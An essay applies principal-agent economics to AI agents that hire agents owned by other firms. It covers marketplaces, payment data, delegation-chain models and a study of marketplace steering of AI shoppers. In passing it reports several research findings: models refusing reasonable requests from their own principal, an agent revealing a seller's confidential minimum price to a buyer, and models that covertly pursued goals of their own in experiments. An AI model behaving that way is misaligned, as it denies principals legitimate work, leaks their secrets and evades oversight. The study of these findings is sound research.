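# Delegation between AI agents that answer to different owners

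## Hiring an AI agent that answers to someone else

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. It searches, writes, runs other software and, increasingly, spends money. When an agent can't do part of a task well or cheaply, it can pass that part to another agent, which may belong to a different company.

Economists have long studied what happens when one person, the *principal*, delegates work to another, the *agent*, who has interests of their own. Suppose an estate agent earns 3% of a house's sale price. Holding out for another $10,000 would bring the owner $9,700 and the estate agent $300, so the estate agent may well prefer a quick sale. The owner has no good way to tell whether a low price is due to a weak market or to the estate agent's lack of effort. The principal-agent problem is this combination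 of diverging interests and conduct that the principal can't fully see. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes how the agent then tends to put its own motives first, withhold information, and act in ways that compromise what the principal wanted.

They add that most AI agents today arguably have no hidden agenda against their users, though models have shown something like one in controlled experiments. When one user works with one AI agent, problems usually arise because the designers gave the agent an incomplete objective or one it can exploit. They expect this to change once agents act for many different people and firms, because an agent will then deal with others whose objectives it doesn't know.

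Suppose a small manufacturer needs a technical manual translated into German within five days and will pay up to $2,000. The manual is for a tender that the firm wants to keep secret. The firm gives the job to its AI agent, which hires a translation agent from a marketplace. The translation agent belongs to another company, and it subcontracts the check of technical terms to a third company.

The manufacturer is the *originating principal*, the person or firm that initially wants the task done. Its own AI agent, which does the hiring, is the *first agent*. The translation agent is a *hired agent* because it takes on work from the first agent but belongs to and serves another owner. The *delegation chain* is the sequence of parties the task passes through. Each contracting step in the chain is a *tier*, counted from the manufacturer, so the translation contract is the first tier here and the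 terminology check is the second.

### Sub-agents, hired agents and counterparties

Instead of hiring another owner's agent, the first agent could give chapter four to a sub-agent, either a copy of itself or another agent that the manufacturer runs. The manufacturer can read the sub-agent's instructions and logs, change the instructions, and shut it down. The sub-agent can still misread the brief or do the chapter badly, but no other owner profits when it does.

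A hired agent works on the same chapter under a contract in which its owner has promised the manufacturer a translation. The owner also writes the agent's instructions, chooses the model that runs it, decides what happens to the text afterwards, and keeps whatever is left of the fee. The manufacturer sees only the listing, the price and, some days later, the translated file.

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) separates three roles: a principal who briefs the agent and receives the results, the agent, and a counterparty, such as the other side in a negotiation, who talks to the agent in a separate channel and may want the opposite of what the principal wants. In one example, a car seller asks $15,000, would accept $12,000, and tells the agent not to reveal that. The buyer asks for the lowest price the seller would take, and the agent reveals it. An agent that habitually helps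 whoever it is talking to will do this, so Li and Shi call that habit the wrong objective here. They tested 13 models in such situations. Nine failed their principal in fewer than a fifth of the test cases, and three failed in more than half, mostly because they refused reasonable requests from their own principal.

The translation agent is hard to classify because its role changes. It is a counterparty until the two sides agree on a price, so the first agent should not tell it about the $2,000 limit. After they agree, it is a hired agent and needs the manual, which is the most sensitive thing the manufacturer has to share.

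Tomašev and colleagues order a delegating agent's options by how much it knows about the other party. It can do the task itself, use a sub-agent whose capabilities it fully knows, hire an outside agent it has come to trust, or try one it has never worked with. This ordering helps estimate whether the job will succeed, but it doesn't account for who owns the other agent, and a translation agent that has done two hundred jobs well still serves its owner on the next one.

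### Why an aligned agent can hire one that isn't

Researchers call an AI system aligned when it pursues what the people it works for intend. Suppose the first agent is perfectly aligned with the manufacturer, so it aims to get a good German manual on time, confidentially, and for no more than $2,000. It compares listings and hires the most promising translation agent, but hiring that agent doesn't change its goals. The translation agent may be perfectly aligned with its own owner, a company that makes more money if a cheaper model handles half the chapters or if the company keeps the manual to train its next system. The manufacturer then gets less than it asked for even though both agents work as designed.

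One decent reply to this is that the owner wants repeat business, so its interests mostly overlap with the manufacturer's. That seems right for anything the manufacturer would notice. It is much weaker for a mistranslated safety warning if nobody at the manufacturer reads German well, and weaker still for a leak of the tender, which leaves no trace in the delivered file. Another decent reply is that the translation agent may run on a model whose developer trained it to be honest with everyone, so it would refuse to cheat a customer. That probably helps against outright lies. But before the agent sees the job, the owner has already decided whether to use a cheaper model and how long to store customers' documents, so the agent has nothing to refuse.

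Intent can also get lost along a chain of agents without anyone gaining from it. Tomašev and colleagues worry about agents that carry out any request that breaks no explicit rule. As a task passes from A to B to C, each such agent passes on small misunderstandings instead of asking about them. In the manufacturer's case, the translation agent writes its own brief for the terminology company. If that brief omits the word "confidential", the terminology company does nothing wrong by treating the text as ordinary.

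### Four outside interests in one translation

Other parties' interests enter the manufacturer's job at four places. The most obvious is the owner of the translation agent, which has quoted a fixed price and so profits from any computing it saves. The next is its subcontractor, a terminology company that has no contract with the manufacturer and may not know the manufacturer exists. Yet it receives a list of part names from which a well-informed reader could guess the product and perhaps the bid.

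The third interest is that of the *platform operator*, the company that runs the marketplace where the agents find each other and trade. If it earns its money from fees, it gains when the first agent hires out work that the agent could have done itself. The fourth interest is that of the company that supplies the first agent, which is easy to overlook because it is closest to the manufacturer. That company may have its own marketplace, or a partner whose services it wants the agent to prefer, and the manufacturer is unlikely to notice a slight bias in a ranking it never sees.

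One company can fill several of these roles at once. The cryptocurrency exchange OKX runs a marketplace for agents and provides the wallet that manages each agent's identity there. It also wrote a payment standard. OKX's *Agents can now do real business, not just make payments* describes the standard as open to all and as covering both negotiation and payment.

### The marketplaces of late 2026

OKX launched that marketplace, OKX AI, in beta on 30 June 2026. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) quotes a company representative calling it "Upwork for Agents", after the site where businesses hire freelancers. Developers list agents with their services and prices, and agents can also post jobs and look for other agents to do them. The announcement describes two ways to pay in stablecoins, which are crypto tokens that track the dollar. Standard services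 charge per call. For complex work, a blockchain contract holds the money in escrow until the provider delivers.

Work on the manual would need escrow, which wasn't ready. Castro (2026), in *OKX Bets on AI Agents Being Crypto's Next Customers*, reported a day after the launch that escrow and dispute resolution were still "coming soon". Fifty providers had taken part in the closed test, and the early business was in cheap, repeatable calls. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* gives two examples. The security firm CertiK checks a crypto wallet or token before an agent trades, and CoinAnk sells market data by the query. The manufacturer with the manual also differs from the intended customers, who are crypto developers and solo entrepreneurs according to PYMNTS's *OKX Launches Marketplace for AI Agents to Do Business* (2026).

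Fetch.ai's platform, Agentverse, came before OKX's and had more than 36,000 registered agents in early 2026. Registration shows only that someone set an agent up, so a registered agent may never have sold anything. Agents on the platform can charge one another through the card processor Stripe or in crypto. Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web*, tested Agentverse and catalogued 62 missing capabilities, including security and economic tools. *Governance by Design* (2026) names three more venues: Daydreams Taskmarket, where agents bid on work; MoltLaunch, which bases hiring on reputation; and the Agent Commerce Protocol of Virtuals. Castro recalls that the price of Virtuals' token fell by roughly 86% after the enthusiasm of January 2025, as usage declined.

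Part of what larger jobs need exists as a published standard. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes ERC-8183, under which a client funds a task, a provider performs it, and an evaluator decides whether the money goes to the provider or back to the client. For the manual, the result would depend heavily on who the evaluator is and whether it can read technical German.

In some "agent marketplaces", the hiring is done by companies rather than agents. *Atomicwork launches certified AI coworker marketplace for enterprise IT and security* (Dotson, 2026) reports the launch on 6 November of one such marketplace, where companies take on AI coworkers for their own departments.

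### How much of this is hiring

Most of the public evidence on agents' spending concerns x402, a payment protocol that Coinbase introduced in May 2025. When an agent requests something from a server, the server returns a price and a payment address. The agent's wallet signs a payment, an intermediary records it on a blockchain, and the server delivers what was requested. A developer funds the wallet in advance, and nobody approves individual purchases. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis for Base, the largest blockchain for x402. By the middle of 2025, Base had carried only about 1,500 of these payments in total. A little over a year later, in the third quarter of 2026, the total had passed 138 million. More than 87% of these payments were for less than 10 cents. The median new wallet now makes its first payment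 18 minutes after its first deposit, compared with 73 days in late 2025.

However, the number of payments is a poor guide to real trade. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) traced 136.7 million payments on Base over 280 days, worth $44.1 million in total. In 85% of them, the money went from a wallet to itself, moved in a closed loop, or stayed inside a cluster of linked wallets. Some of those clusters may be legitimate internal bookkeeping, but none of these payments shows one party buying from another. Intermediaries cover the transaction fees, so inflating the count costs the payer almost nothing. Ling and colleagues could prove that $187,861 reached a service listed in Coinbase's catalogue, and they put the upper limit for independent trade at about $20.3 million.

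Other counts differ widely in size, but they also attribute most of the volume to sources other than agents. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, found $52.7 million across three blockchains and judged that most of it did not come from agents. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) used a broader definition, which included one very large flow through a bridge between blockchains, and put the agents' own share for August at only thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

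None of these counts separates hiring from shopping, so any split has to be based on what the sellers offer. Shopping usually means making an immediate purchase for a person, such as when an assistant finds a pair of shoes and buys them.

Hiring means having another party produce something to order, as with the manual. Shopping on a person's behalf has its own tools. *Agents* (Choudary, 2026) describes consumer agents such as Muse and Instinct that search, evaluate and eventually buy for their user, and Hodge lists a standard from OpenAI and Stripe that connects assistants to merchants. Counts of x402 payments probably miss most of this shopping.

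The Chainalysis figures mostly cover a third kind of purchase. FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the figures, ranks model inference first (answers from a language model, priced per unit of text) and data and search services next. An agent that pays two cents for an answer has bought a little work from someone else's system, so the principal-agent problem applies on a small scale, but the most it can lose on the price is about two cents. Commissioned jobs on the scale of the manual seem to be a very small part of the total, though their exact share is unknown.

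In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) predicted that agents would trade at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight. Agents now trade at such speeds, but they do not yet order work from one another at such a scale.

### The steps of a delegation

For the manufacturer's manual, the decisions fall in roughly this order, though some overlap (bargaining, for instance, already gives things away before there is a contract):

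1. The first agent decides whether to hire at all, and how many tiers the work may pass through.
2. It chooses a marketplace.
3. It chooses a translation agent there, largely on the strength of past customers' feedback.
4. It decides what to tell that agent about the manual and the tender.
5. It may split the manual among several providers, so that none of them holds all of it.
6. It bargains over the price without revealing the $2,000 limit.
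7. The parties settle the contract, including who pays if the German is wrong or the tender leaks.
8. The first agent grants access to files and money, and limits how much of that access the translation agent can pass to the terminology company.
9. It checks the German text that comes back, and accepts or rejects it.

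## Deciding whether to hire out, and through how many tiers

The manufacturer's agent can translate the manual itself, hire a translation agent, or hire an agent that will find a translation agent for it. The last option can make sense because the manufacturer's agent may not know which translators handle German safety terms well, and a company that does know can charge for that knowledge. But every company the job passes through wants a margin. Economists worked out how those margins add up long before AI agents existed, mostly for firms and their suppliers.

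### What one more tier costs

Suppose the finished German manual is worth $2,000 to the manufacturer. Only the translation agent's owner knows its own cost of doing the job. To everyone else, any cost from $0 to $2,000 looks equally likely. The first agent makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the owner accepts if the offer covers that cost.

An offer of p dollars has a p/2,000 chance of being accepted, and leaves the manufacturer with 2,000 − p if it is. The expected gain is (2,000 − p) × p/2,000, which peaks at p = 1,000. At that price, the owner accepts half the time and the manufacturer gains $1,000 from each accepted offer, for an expected gain of $500. An owner whose true cost is $400 gets $600 more than it needed. That $600 is an *information rent*, the money a party earns because others don't know its true costs.

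The manufacturer could instead hire through an intermediary, a company whose agent passes the whole job on to the translator. The manufacturer promises the intermediary P dollars on delivery. The intermediary doesn't know the translator's cost either, so it solves the same problem with P in place of 2,000 and offers the translator half of P. The manufacturer's best promise is still $1,000, but the translator now gets an offer of $500 and accepts only a quarter of the time, so the manufacturer's expected gain drops to $250. With a second intermediary, the translator gets an offer of $250 and the manufacturer's expected gain is $125.

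| Intermediaries | Tiers | Manufacturer's payment on delivery | Offer to the translator | Chance of delivery | Manufacturer's expected gain | Expected gain of all parties together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1/2 | $500 | $750 |
| 1 | 2 | $1,000 | $500 | 1/4 | $250 | $438 |
| 2 | 3 | $1,000 | $250 | 1/8 | $125 | $234 |

The manufacturer always pays the same price for each job, but it loses because fewer jobs get done. A translator with a cost of $700 would have taken the direct offer, but with an intermediary it is never offered more than $500. The intermediary's profit doesn't make up for the lost jobs, as the last column shows. Economists call this double marginalisation, because each company adds its own margin without counting what that margin costs the others.

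*Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* (Mookherjee, 2006), a survey of this research, gives the general version. It compares a principal who contracts directly with two suppliers to one who contracts only with a prime supplier and leaves it to hire the other. Delegating to the prime supplier causes two problems. One is that rents cascade. The subcontractor earns a rent because the prime supplier doesn't know its costs, and the prime supplier then earns a further markup because the principal doesn't know what the subcontractor charged.

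The other problem is that the prime supplier keeps more work than the principal would like, because its rent grows roughly with the amount of work it does itself. In the manual's case, the owner of the translation agent has a reason to run the terminology check on its own model even when the terminology company would do it better for less. This conflicts with the platform operator's interest in more hiring.

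McAfee and McMillan (1995), in *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale*, conclude that the cost of private information rises with the distance between the person who holds it and the person who decides. They also conclude that a hierarchy needs rents to function, so a long one may not survive in a competitive industry. If this carries over to hired agents, long delegation chains should be rare wherever a buyer can find a shorter one.

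### When an extra tier costs nothing

The manufacturer can get its $500 back by charging the intermediary $500 in advance and promising it the full $2,000 on delivery. The intermediary now faces the same problem the manufacturer faced at the start, so it offers the translator $1,000. It expects to make $500 from the job, which just covers the fee. The manufacturer has $500 whatever happens. The first intermediary can sell the job to a second on the same terms, and the extra tier again costs nothing.

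This arrangement is risky for the intermediary, which is equally likely to lose $500 because the translator refuses or to gain $500. An owner that dislikes risk would want a discount for taking that risk. An owner with no assets can't pay the fee at all, so the manufacturer's expected gain falls back to $250. A partial payment still helps. If the intermediary can pay $125 up front, the manufacturer can accept that and promise $1,000 on delivery, which raises its expected gain to $375 and recovers half of the loss.

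The intermediary also has to pay the fee before it asks the translator. If it can ask first and pay only once the translator agrees, the fee and the $2,000 amount to a price of $1,500 on delivery. The intermediary then offers the translator $750, which succeeds three times in eight, and the manufacturer expects $187.50, less than it would with no fee.

For a prime supplier that also does some of the work itself, Mookherjee gives three conditions under which delegation costs the principal nothing:

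- The principal observes either what the prime supplier pays the subcontractor or how much of the work the prime supplier keeps.
- The principal contracts with the prime supplier before the prime supplier contracts or communicates with the subcontractor.
- The prime supplier is risk-neutral, meaning it cares only about its average profit, and it can bear losses.

If the principal can observe the subcontract, it can subsidise work that the prime supplier passes on, or tax work that the supplier keeps, to correct the tendency to pass on too little. It doesn't need to observe the subcontract when the intermediary translates nothing, as in the calculation above, or when one supplier's work can't replace the other's at all. The conditions on timing and risk let the principal collect the rents in advance, as with the $500 fee. Except in some unusual cases, the principal needs all three conditions.

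*Incentives and Coordination in Hierarchies* (Mookherjee and Reichelstein, 2001) extends the result to organisations with many layers and branches. Contracts travel down the hierarchy, cost reports travel up, and production targets travel down again. Each manager's pay rises in proportion to a measure of their own department's profit. Under essentially the same conditions, adding layers causes no loss of control.

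Hired AI agents probably meet these conditions less often than large suppliers do. Observing the subcontract might be easier than usual, since x402 payments are recorded on a public blockchain, where the first agent could look for a transfer from the translation agent's wallet. The timing is harder to enforce, because an agent can get a quote from a subcontractor in the second before it answers an offer. Mookherjee thought this difficult to prevent even among ordinary firms. The provider must also be able to bear losses, and the survey suggests that the result suits a prime contractor that is "a large firm with deep pockets". A developer who lists an agent on a marketplace may have little money to lose. The escrow that these marketplaces offer or promise ties up the client's money, but the remedy requires tying up the provider's. The rows of the table are probably a better guide to such a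 marketplace than the version with the fee.

The models don't explain why anyone uses intermediaries, because their assumptions exclude the main reasons for doing so. If communication is free and the principal can commit to its contracts, the principal can match any result of a chain by collecting everyone's information and giving the instructions itself. Economists call this the revelation principle. Delegation can therefore at best match direct contracting in these models, and Mookherjee considers this focus on the drawbacks of delegation the biggest gap in the research.

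In Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1992), however, suppliers can send only a limited number of different messages, too few to describe their costs exactly. Delegation then beats the usual forms of direct contracting, because the prime supplier can act on details it couldn't report. This again depends on the three conditions, and if one of them fails, direct contracting can do better.

AI agents can exchange long messages with almost no effort, which weakens this case for intermediaries. The first agent could question twenty translation agents itself. However, easier communication also makes an intermediary easier to watch. Mookherjee makes the same point about computers in firms and leaves open which effect is larger. The first agent can't easily get reliable knowledge of who is good by asking, and an intermediary who has that knowledge seems a better reason to pay for an extra tier.

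### What collusion changes

The results so far hold only if the prime supplier and the subcontractor have no secret agreement. If the principal subsidises subcontracting, the two can overreport it and split the subsidy. Agents can fake records of subcontracting cheaply, and most of the x402 payments that Ling and colleagues traced didn't show one party buying from another. A payment to a "terminology company" is weak evidence that a terminology check took place unless the first agent knows who owns the receiving wallet.

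Collusion also hurts a principal who contracts with everyone directly, because separate suppliers can coordinate their prices. The papers that Mookherjee surveys disagree about whether it hurts a principal who delegates more. Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2004) find that delegating to one of two suppliers is always worse than contracting with both. Baliga and Sjöström (1998) study hidden effort instead of hidden costs, with an output that can't be divided, and find that delegation does just as well as direct contracting in a wide range of cases. Mookherjee admits that the intuition behind these differences isn't very clear.

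In this work, a subcontractor that already holds an offer from the principal can turn down a bad deal from the prime supplier. The first agent could use this by publishing its own open offer for the terminology check. The translation agent would have to match that offer, so it couldn't offer the terminology company worse terms, even if the first agent never hires that company directly.

Mookherjee and Tsumagari also consider a middleman that produces nothing but knows every supplier's costs. Hiring one helps if the suppliers' work is complementary, though only under extra assumptions about how costs vary, and hurts if the suppliers can replace one another. A translation and a terminology check are complements, so a well-informed coordinator might be worth its fee. Two translation agents that could each do the same chapters are substitutes, and a middleman representing both removes the competition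 between them.

### Dictating the subcontract, or seeing only the result

The manufacturer might dictate what the intermediary may offer instead of adjusting the intermediary's pay. In *Delegated Contracting*, Thereze and Vaidya (2026) study a principal who can't deal with the supplier and can only set a list of permitted menus. A menu is a set of contracts, such as several combinations of price and quantity. The intermediary, which has private information of its own, picks a permitted menu, and the supplier then chooses a contract from it or walks away.

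According to the theorem, the principal can bring about an outcome this way if and only if two conditions hold. The delegate must want to take part and to act on its true information, given what it expects of the supplier. The supplier's condition is stricter, because it must want to take part and to choose the contract meant for it even if it knows everything the delegate knows.

The test is stricter because the delegate's choice of menu can reveal its private information, and the supplier can react to that before it signs. A principal who dealt with both directly could keep each uninformed about the other, and the deal would have to be acceptable to the supplier only on average. Delegation rules out only the outcomes that depend on keeping the supplier uninformed. The proof covers cases where the supplier's payoff doesn't depend on the delegate's information, and some cases where the supplier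 is better informed than the delegate.

The manual easily passes the test because the translator's decision to accept $1,000 depends only on its own cost, not on anything the intermediary knows. If the manufacturer can require the intermediary to offer the translator $1,000, and adds a few dollars for the intermediary's work, it again expects almost $500, without any advance fee.

Thereze and Vaidya's procurement example is closer to the first agent's position. A department buys for an organisation and knows better than the organisation what the purchase is worth, but it tends to overspend. Under fairly standard assumptions, the organisation should let the department bargain as it likes below a cap on expected spending. If high-cost suppliers are more common than low-cost ones, setting a maximum price for each quantity is simpler and works equally well. The manufacturer could set one ceiling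 for the safety chapters alone and another, $2,000, for the whole manual. Such a rule is useful if the company that supplies the first agent gains when the agent spends more.

In other settings, delegation does harm. Suppose two partners jointly own an asset, and the principal wants it to go to whichever of them values it more. The principal can arrange this without a subsidy by dealing with both partners if their shares are similar, but never when it must go through one of them, whatever their shares.

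The weak point for a marketplace is Thereze and Vaidya's assumption that the principal can observe and enforce the downstream contract, which rules out secret deals. If the translator secretly returns $500 of its $1,000 to the intermediary, it is in effect working for $500, and the manufacturer is back at about $250.

At the other extreme, the principal sees only the result. *Contracting with a Mechanism Designer* (Bai, Feng and colleagues, 2025) models a client, a platform and a pool of workers. The platform chooses how to recruit and what to pay, and the client can't observe either. The client can only promise payments that depend on how well the job turns out, and these can't be negative, so the client can't charge the platform an advance fee. If the workers are all equally likely to do the job well, the client's best contract gives the platform a fixed share of the job's value.

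In one example, a task has a 50% chance of producing a reward of 4, and two workers have costs anywhere between 0 and 1. The client does best by promising the platform about 42% of the reward, which leaves the client with an expected gain of 0.77. Hiring the workers directly would yield 1.33, so using the platform reduces the client's expected gain by 42%. In the worst case, under a common assumption that excludes very spread-out costs, direct hiring is worth about three times as much to the client as going through the platform.

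For a given distribution of this kind, the loss from using an intermediary shrinks toward zero as more workers compete. With the manual's numbers in this model and ten competing translators, the manufacturer would gain about $1,640 if it ran the best possible auction itself and about $1,120 through an intermediary. With a hundred translators, the figures are about $1,960 and $1,810. The loss therefore falls from 50% with one translator to 31% with ten and 8% with a hundred.

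This makes the number of workers in the market important, but the client may not know it, and a marketplace's count of registered agents isn't enough to establish it. Bai and colleagues show that if the number could be anything from one upwards, no contract limits the client's loss.

### Whose interests a model should include

Several researchers have proposed applying this theory to AI systems. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) considers a supervisor agent that assigns subtasks to specialised agents and combines their answers. The supervisor doesn't see everything a sub-agent has read, can't interpret the model's parameters, and usually gets an explanation written afterwards instead of the actual reasoning. It therefore faces both of the classic problems, *adverse selection* (what the principal can't know about an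 agent before hiring it) and *moral hazard* (what it can't see the agent do afterwards).

In one example, a mine owner can't observe how hard a miner works. With a fixed wage, the miner puts in little effort, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for a good find makes hard work worthwhile for the miner and raises expected profit to about $1,433. It is less obvious what would serve as a bonus for a language model. Rauba and colleagues argue that the conflict of interest lies in the model itself, citing experiments in which models covertly pursued goals of their own.

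In *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management*, Kurz, Magg and colleagues (2026) consider a client who hires a wealth manager, who in turn instructs an AI system. The manager is therefore both the client's agent and the system's principal. The paper proposes writing the client's and the manager's interests into the system's objective, with explicit weights and legal limits, so that a reviewer can see how they are traded off.

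In six of the eight decisions they simulated, this led the system to choose a higher level of service than was best for the client. Each time, the client gave up between €1,178 and €2,264, and the manager gained between €3,062 and €10,381. The researchers made up the clients and the weights, so the amounts don't indicate what real managers take. But the simulation shows how an AI system can cost the client money by following instructions that include the manager's interest.

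Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, assume, contrary to Rauba and colleagues, that an artificial agent has no interests of its own. They conclude that incentive pay is useless, leaving only monitoring and built-in limits. That may well be right for a sub-agent that the manufacturer runs. The dispute matters less for a hired agent, because a bonus or a penalty can still change which model its owner runs and how many hours of human checking the owner buys.

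### Does intent fade at a fixed rate?

Darapaneni and colleagues also offer a formula for how much of the principal's intent a chain loses. If each step loses a share e, the chain has lost 1 − (1 − e)^k after k steps. With a 3% loss per step, that comes to 14.1% after five steps and 26.3% after ten. The 3% is an illustrative figure, not a measured one.

*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) traces the formula to the economist Oliver Williamson, who used it in 1967 to explain why firms don't grow without limit. Williamson drew on experiments in which people passed a message or a picture along a line. In one, eighteen people redrew a sketch of an owl, each working from the previous drawing, and the last version was recognisably a cat.

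The formula assumes that every step loses the same share and that nothing lost is recovered. Marris and Mueller (1980) objected that good monitoring could correct errors. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a copy can never be more faithful than its original. That is true when each person redraws the previous person's drawing, but software agents needn't work from the previous copy. The manufacturer can attach its own brief to the job word for word, so that even the fifth agent in the chain can read it. This would prevent many accidental losses, but it also shows the brief to everyone in the chain, which is a drawback when the tender is secret.

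A "share of intent" is also hard to define. Dropping one word from a thirty-three-word brief removes about 3% of the text, which does no harm if the word is "the" but may cause the manufacturer to lose the tender if the word is "confidential".

Conflicting interests are a more serious problem. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, points out that Williamson never explained where the loss at each level comes from, and that self-interested behaviour plays no part in the formal model. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) tried to fill the gap with a model in which workers decide how hard to work based on their wages and the chance that a supervisor checks on them, and supervisors need supervision too. The loss per level then depends on the firm's choices about pay and monitoring. Calvo and Wellisz concluded that extra levels don't limit a firm's size if workers can't tell when someone is checking,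 but van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn dispute this result.

In the tier calculation, every message arrives intact, yet the manufacturer still loses half of its remaining expected gain with each intermediary. The total loss is 1 − (1 − e)^k, where e is 50% and k is the number of intermediaries, but this formula fits neatly because the calculation assumes evenly spread costs. A clearer brief would not reduce the 50% loss, whereas an advance fee of $500 would eliminate it, and competition among ten translators would reduce the loss from one intermediary to 31%. Because e depends on the contract and the market, a value measured in one chain can't be reused for another.

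Self-interest also biases the losses. An honest misreading may cost the translation agent's owner money as easily as save it, but a self-interested owner will drop the requirements that are expensive to meet and hard to check, and so will the next owner. If two companies in the chain collude or belong to the same group, their losses aren't independent either, and multiplying them makes no sense. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge part of this by restricting their model to a single organisation. The formula is a reasonable way to think about misunderstandings among the manufacturer's own sub-agents, but for a chain of hired agents it probably leaves out the larger part of the loss.

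### Where hiring out stops paying

The calculations so far leave out the costs of searching, negotiating and checking. Economists have long used these costs to explain why firms do some things in-house. Exchanging offers may cost AI agents only cents, but checking a technical manual in German still takes a person who can read it.

How much to check is partly a choice. Darapaneni and colleagues compare the cost of reviewing one action with the expected harm from leaving it unreviewed, which grows as more unreviewed actions build on one another. In their example, it is best to review roughly a fifth of the actions when the harm is about a third of the review cost, more than nine tenths when it is 80%, and all of them when it is above 100%. They stress that nobody has estimated these quantities for a real system. The pattern still suggests checking safety warnings in the manual more often than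 captions.

The first agent could also translate the manual itself. Suppose its own translation, after an employee has cleaned it up, would leave the manufacturer $300 better off, that there is still time for this if a hire falls through, and that checking a hired agent's work costs $200. A delivered translation is then worth $1,500 more than the agent's own. The best direct offer is half of that, $750, which succeeds 37.5% of the time, so trying to hire adds about $281 on average. One intermediary cuts this to $141 and two cut it to $70. If writing the brief, searching and negotiating cost $100 in staff time and computing, the manufacturer still gains $181 by hiring directly and $41 by hiring through one intermediary, but loses $30 by hiring through two.

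Small jobs stop being worth hiring out after fewer tiers. If a job is worth V and its cost could be anything from zero to V, hiring directly brings an expected gain of V/4, and each intermediary halves that gain. With a fixed overhead of $10 and no in-house alternative, a job must be worth more than $40 to justify hiring directly, more than $80 with one intermediary and more than $160 with two. A two-cent data query is worth buying only if the overhead is almost zero, which helps explain why agents today buy so much at posted prices, without negotiating.

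## Choosing a marketplace that has interests of its own

Once the first agent has decided to hire a translation agent directly, it needs a marketplace to find one. The marketplace's operator decides which translation agents appear at the top of the results, what a buyer can learn about them, and when. The operator usually runs the ratings too.

### How the operator earns its money

The most familiar source of income is commission. Suppose the operator takes 10%, and two translation agents would do the manual equally well, one for $1,200 and the other for $1,800. The operator earns $120 if the manufacturer's agent hires the cheaper one and $180 if it hires the more expensive one, so it earns $60 more when the manufacturer overpays by $600. It earns nothing if the manufacturer's agent hires on another marketplace. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*,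 model a platform that hosts two of three competing products and takes commission only on those two. An AI shopper that can also reach the third product may serve its user better while costing the platform money.

The operator can also sell prominent positions. Suppose two owners each charge $1,500 to translate the manual. One spends $300 using a cheap model, and the other spends $1,000, which includes paying a German engineer to review the text. The first owner keeps $1,200 and can outbid the second, who keeps $500. Repeat business could give the second owner the advantage, but only if customers can tell the difference between the two translations.

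If the operator lists its own translation agent, it keeps the whole margin. At the same price, and if the agent costs $400 to run, the operator would earn $1,100 from its own agent and $150 in commission from anyone else's.

The last source is the data the operator gets from searches. If the first agent searches for a German translator who can translate pump manuals within five days, the operator gets a hint about the tender, even if the agent hires nobody.

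### How easily an operator can steer an agent

In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) tested how AI agents cope with a marketplace that favours some products. They built nine simulated marketplaces modelled on real ones, including sites for general retail, food delivery, short-term lodging and freelance services. An agent receives a request, searches the site in a browser and buys something. For each of the 52 requests, exactly one of about 70 products is the best choice, because it meets every requirement and is the best on every preference the user stated.

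Each task comes in two versions with the same catalogue, prices and product facts. In the control version, the marketplace doesn't steer the agent. In the other, it uses eight methods at once to promote six products, which the researchers picked at random from those that were not the best. In both, the agent can find every fact it needs before it pays.

Five models made 780 attempts in each version. They bought the best product in 78.6% of control runs and 17.3% of steered runs. The most robust model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a low reasoning setting, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. Most of the wrong purchases in steered runs were of promoted products, which the models bought in 62.8% of those runs, compared with 1.3% of control runs. The wrong purchases usually met the user's preferences poorly, averaging about 0.11 with steering and 0.23 without on a scale from 0 to 1.

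Li and colleagues also tried each method alone in the general shop, running GPT-5.6 Sol at the low setting 60 times per method. The translation examples in the table are invented.

| Method | What it could look like for the manual | Best product bought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | | 100% |
| Sponsored placement | An agent's owner pays for a labelled slot at the top | 63% |
| Preferential ranking | The operator's own agent comes first by default | 75% |
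| Late disclosure of costs | The listed price excludes diagrams and tables | 83% |
| Defaults and bundles | The order form already includes a layout service | 90% |
| Promotional framing | "20% off this week" | 93% |
| Friction | Removing the layout service takes several extra steps | 95% |
| Badges and prominent ratings | "Trusted partner" | 97% |
| Scarcity and popularity | "Two slots left today" | 98% |
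| All eight together | | 52% |

The methods that control what the agent sees first cause the most wrong purchases, followed by hiding part of the price until later. The figures near the bottom are weak evidence, since 98% means one wrong purchase in 60 runs. The effects also overlap heavily. The separate losses add up to 105 percentage points, but all eight methods together lower the share of correct purchases by 48 points, only 12 more than sponsored placement alone.

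Position affects what an agent buys as well as what it notices. In another test, the researchers moved one inferior product from its usual place to a sponsored slot near the top. Before the move, agents opened its page in 45 of 60 runs and never bought it. After the move, they opened it in all 60 and bought it in 48.

More reasoning makes agents much more likely to buy the best product. With all eight methods active in the general shop, GPT-5.6 Sol bought it in 51.7% of runs at the low reasoning setting and 90.0% at the high setting. The older GPT-5.5 rose from 11.7% at low to 50.0% at medium, but didn't improve beyond that. Newer models also did better at the low setting, where GPT-5 never bought the best product, so the current generation may well be harder to steer.

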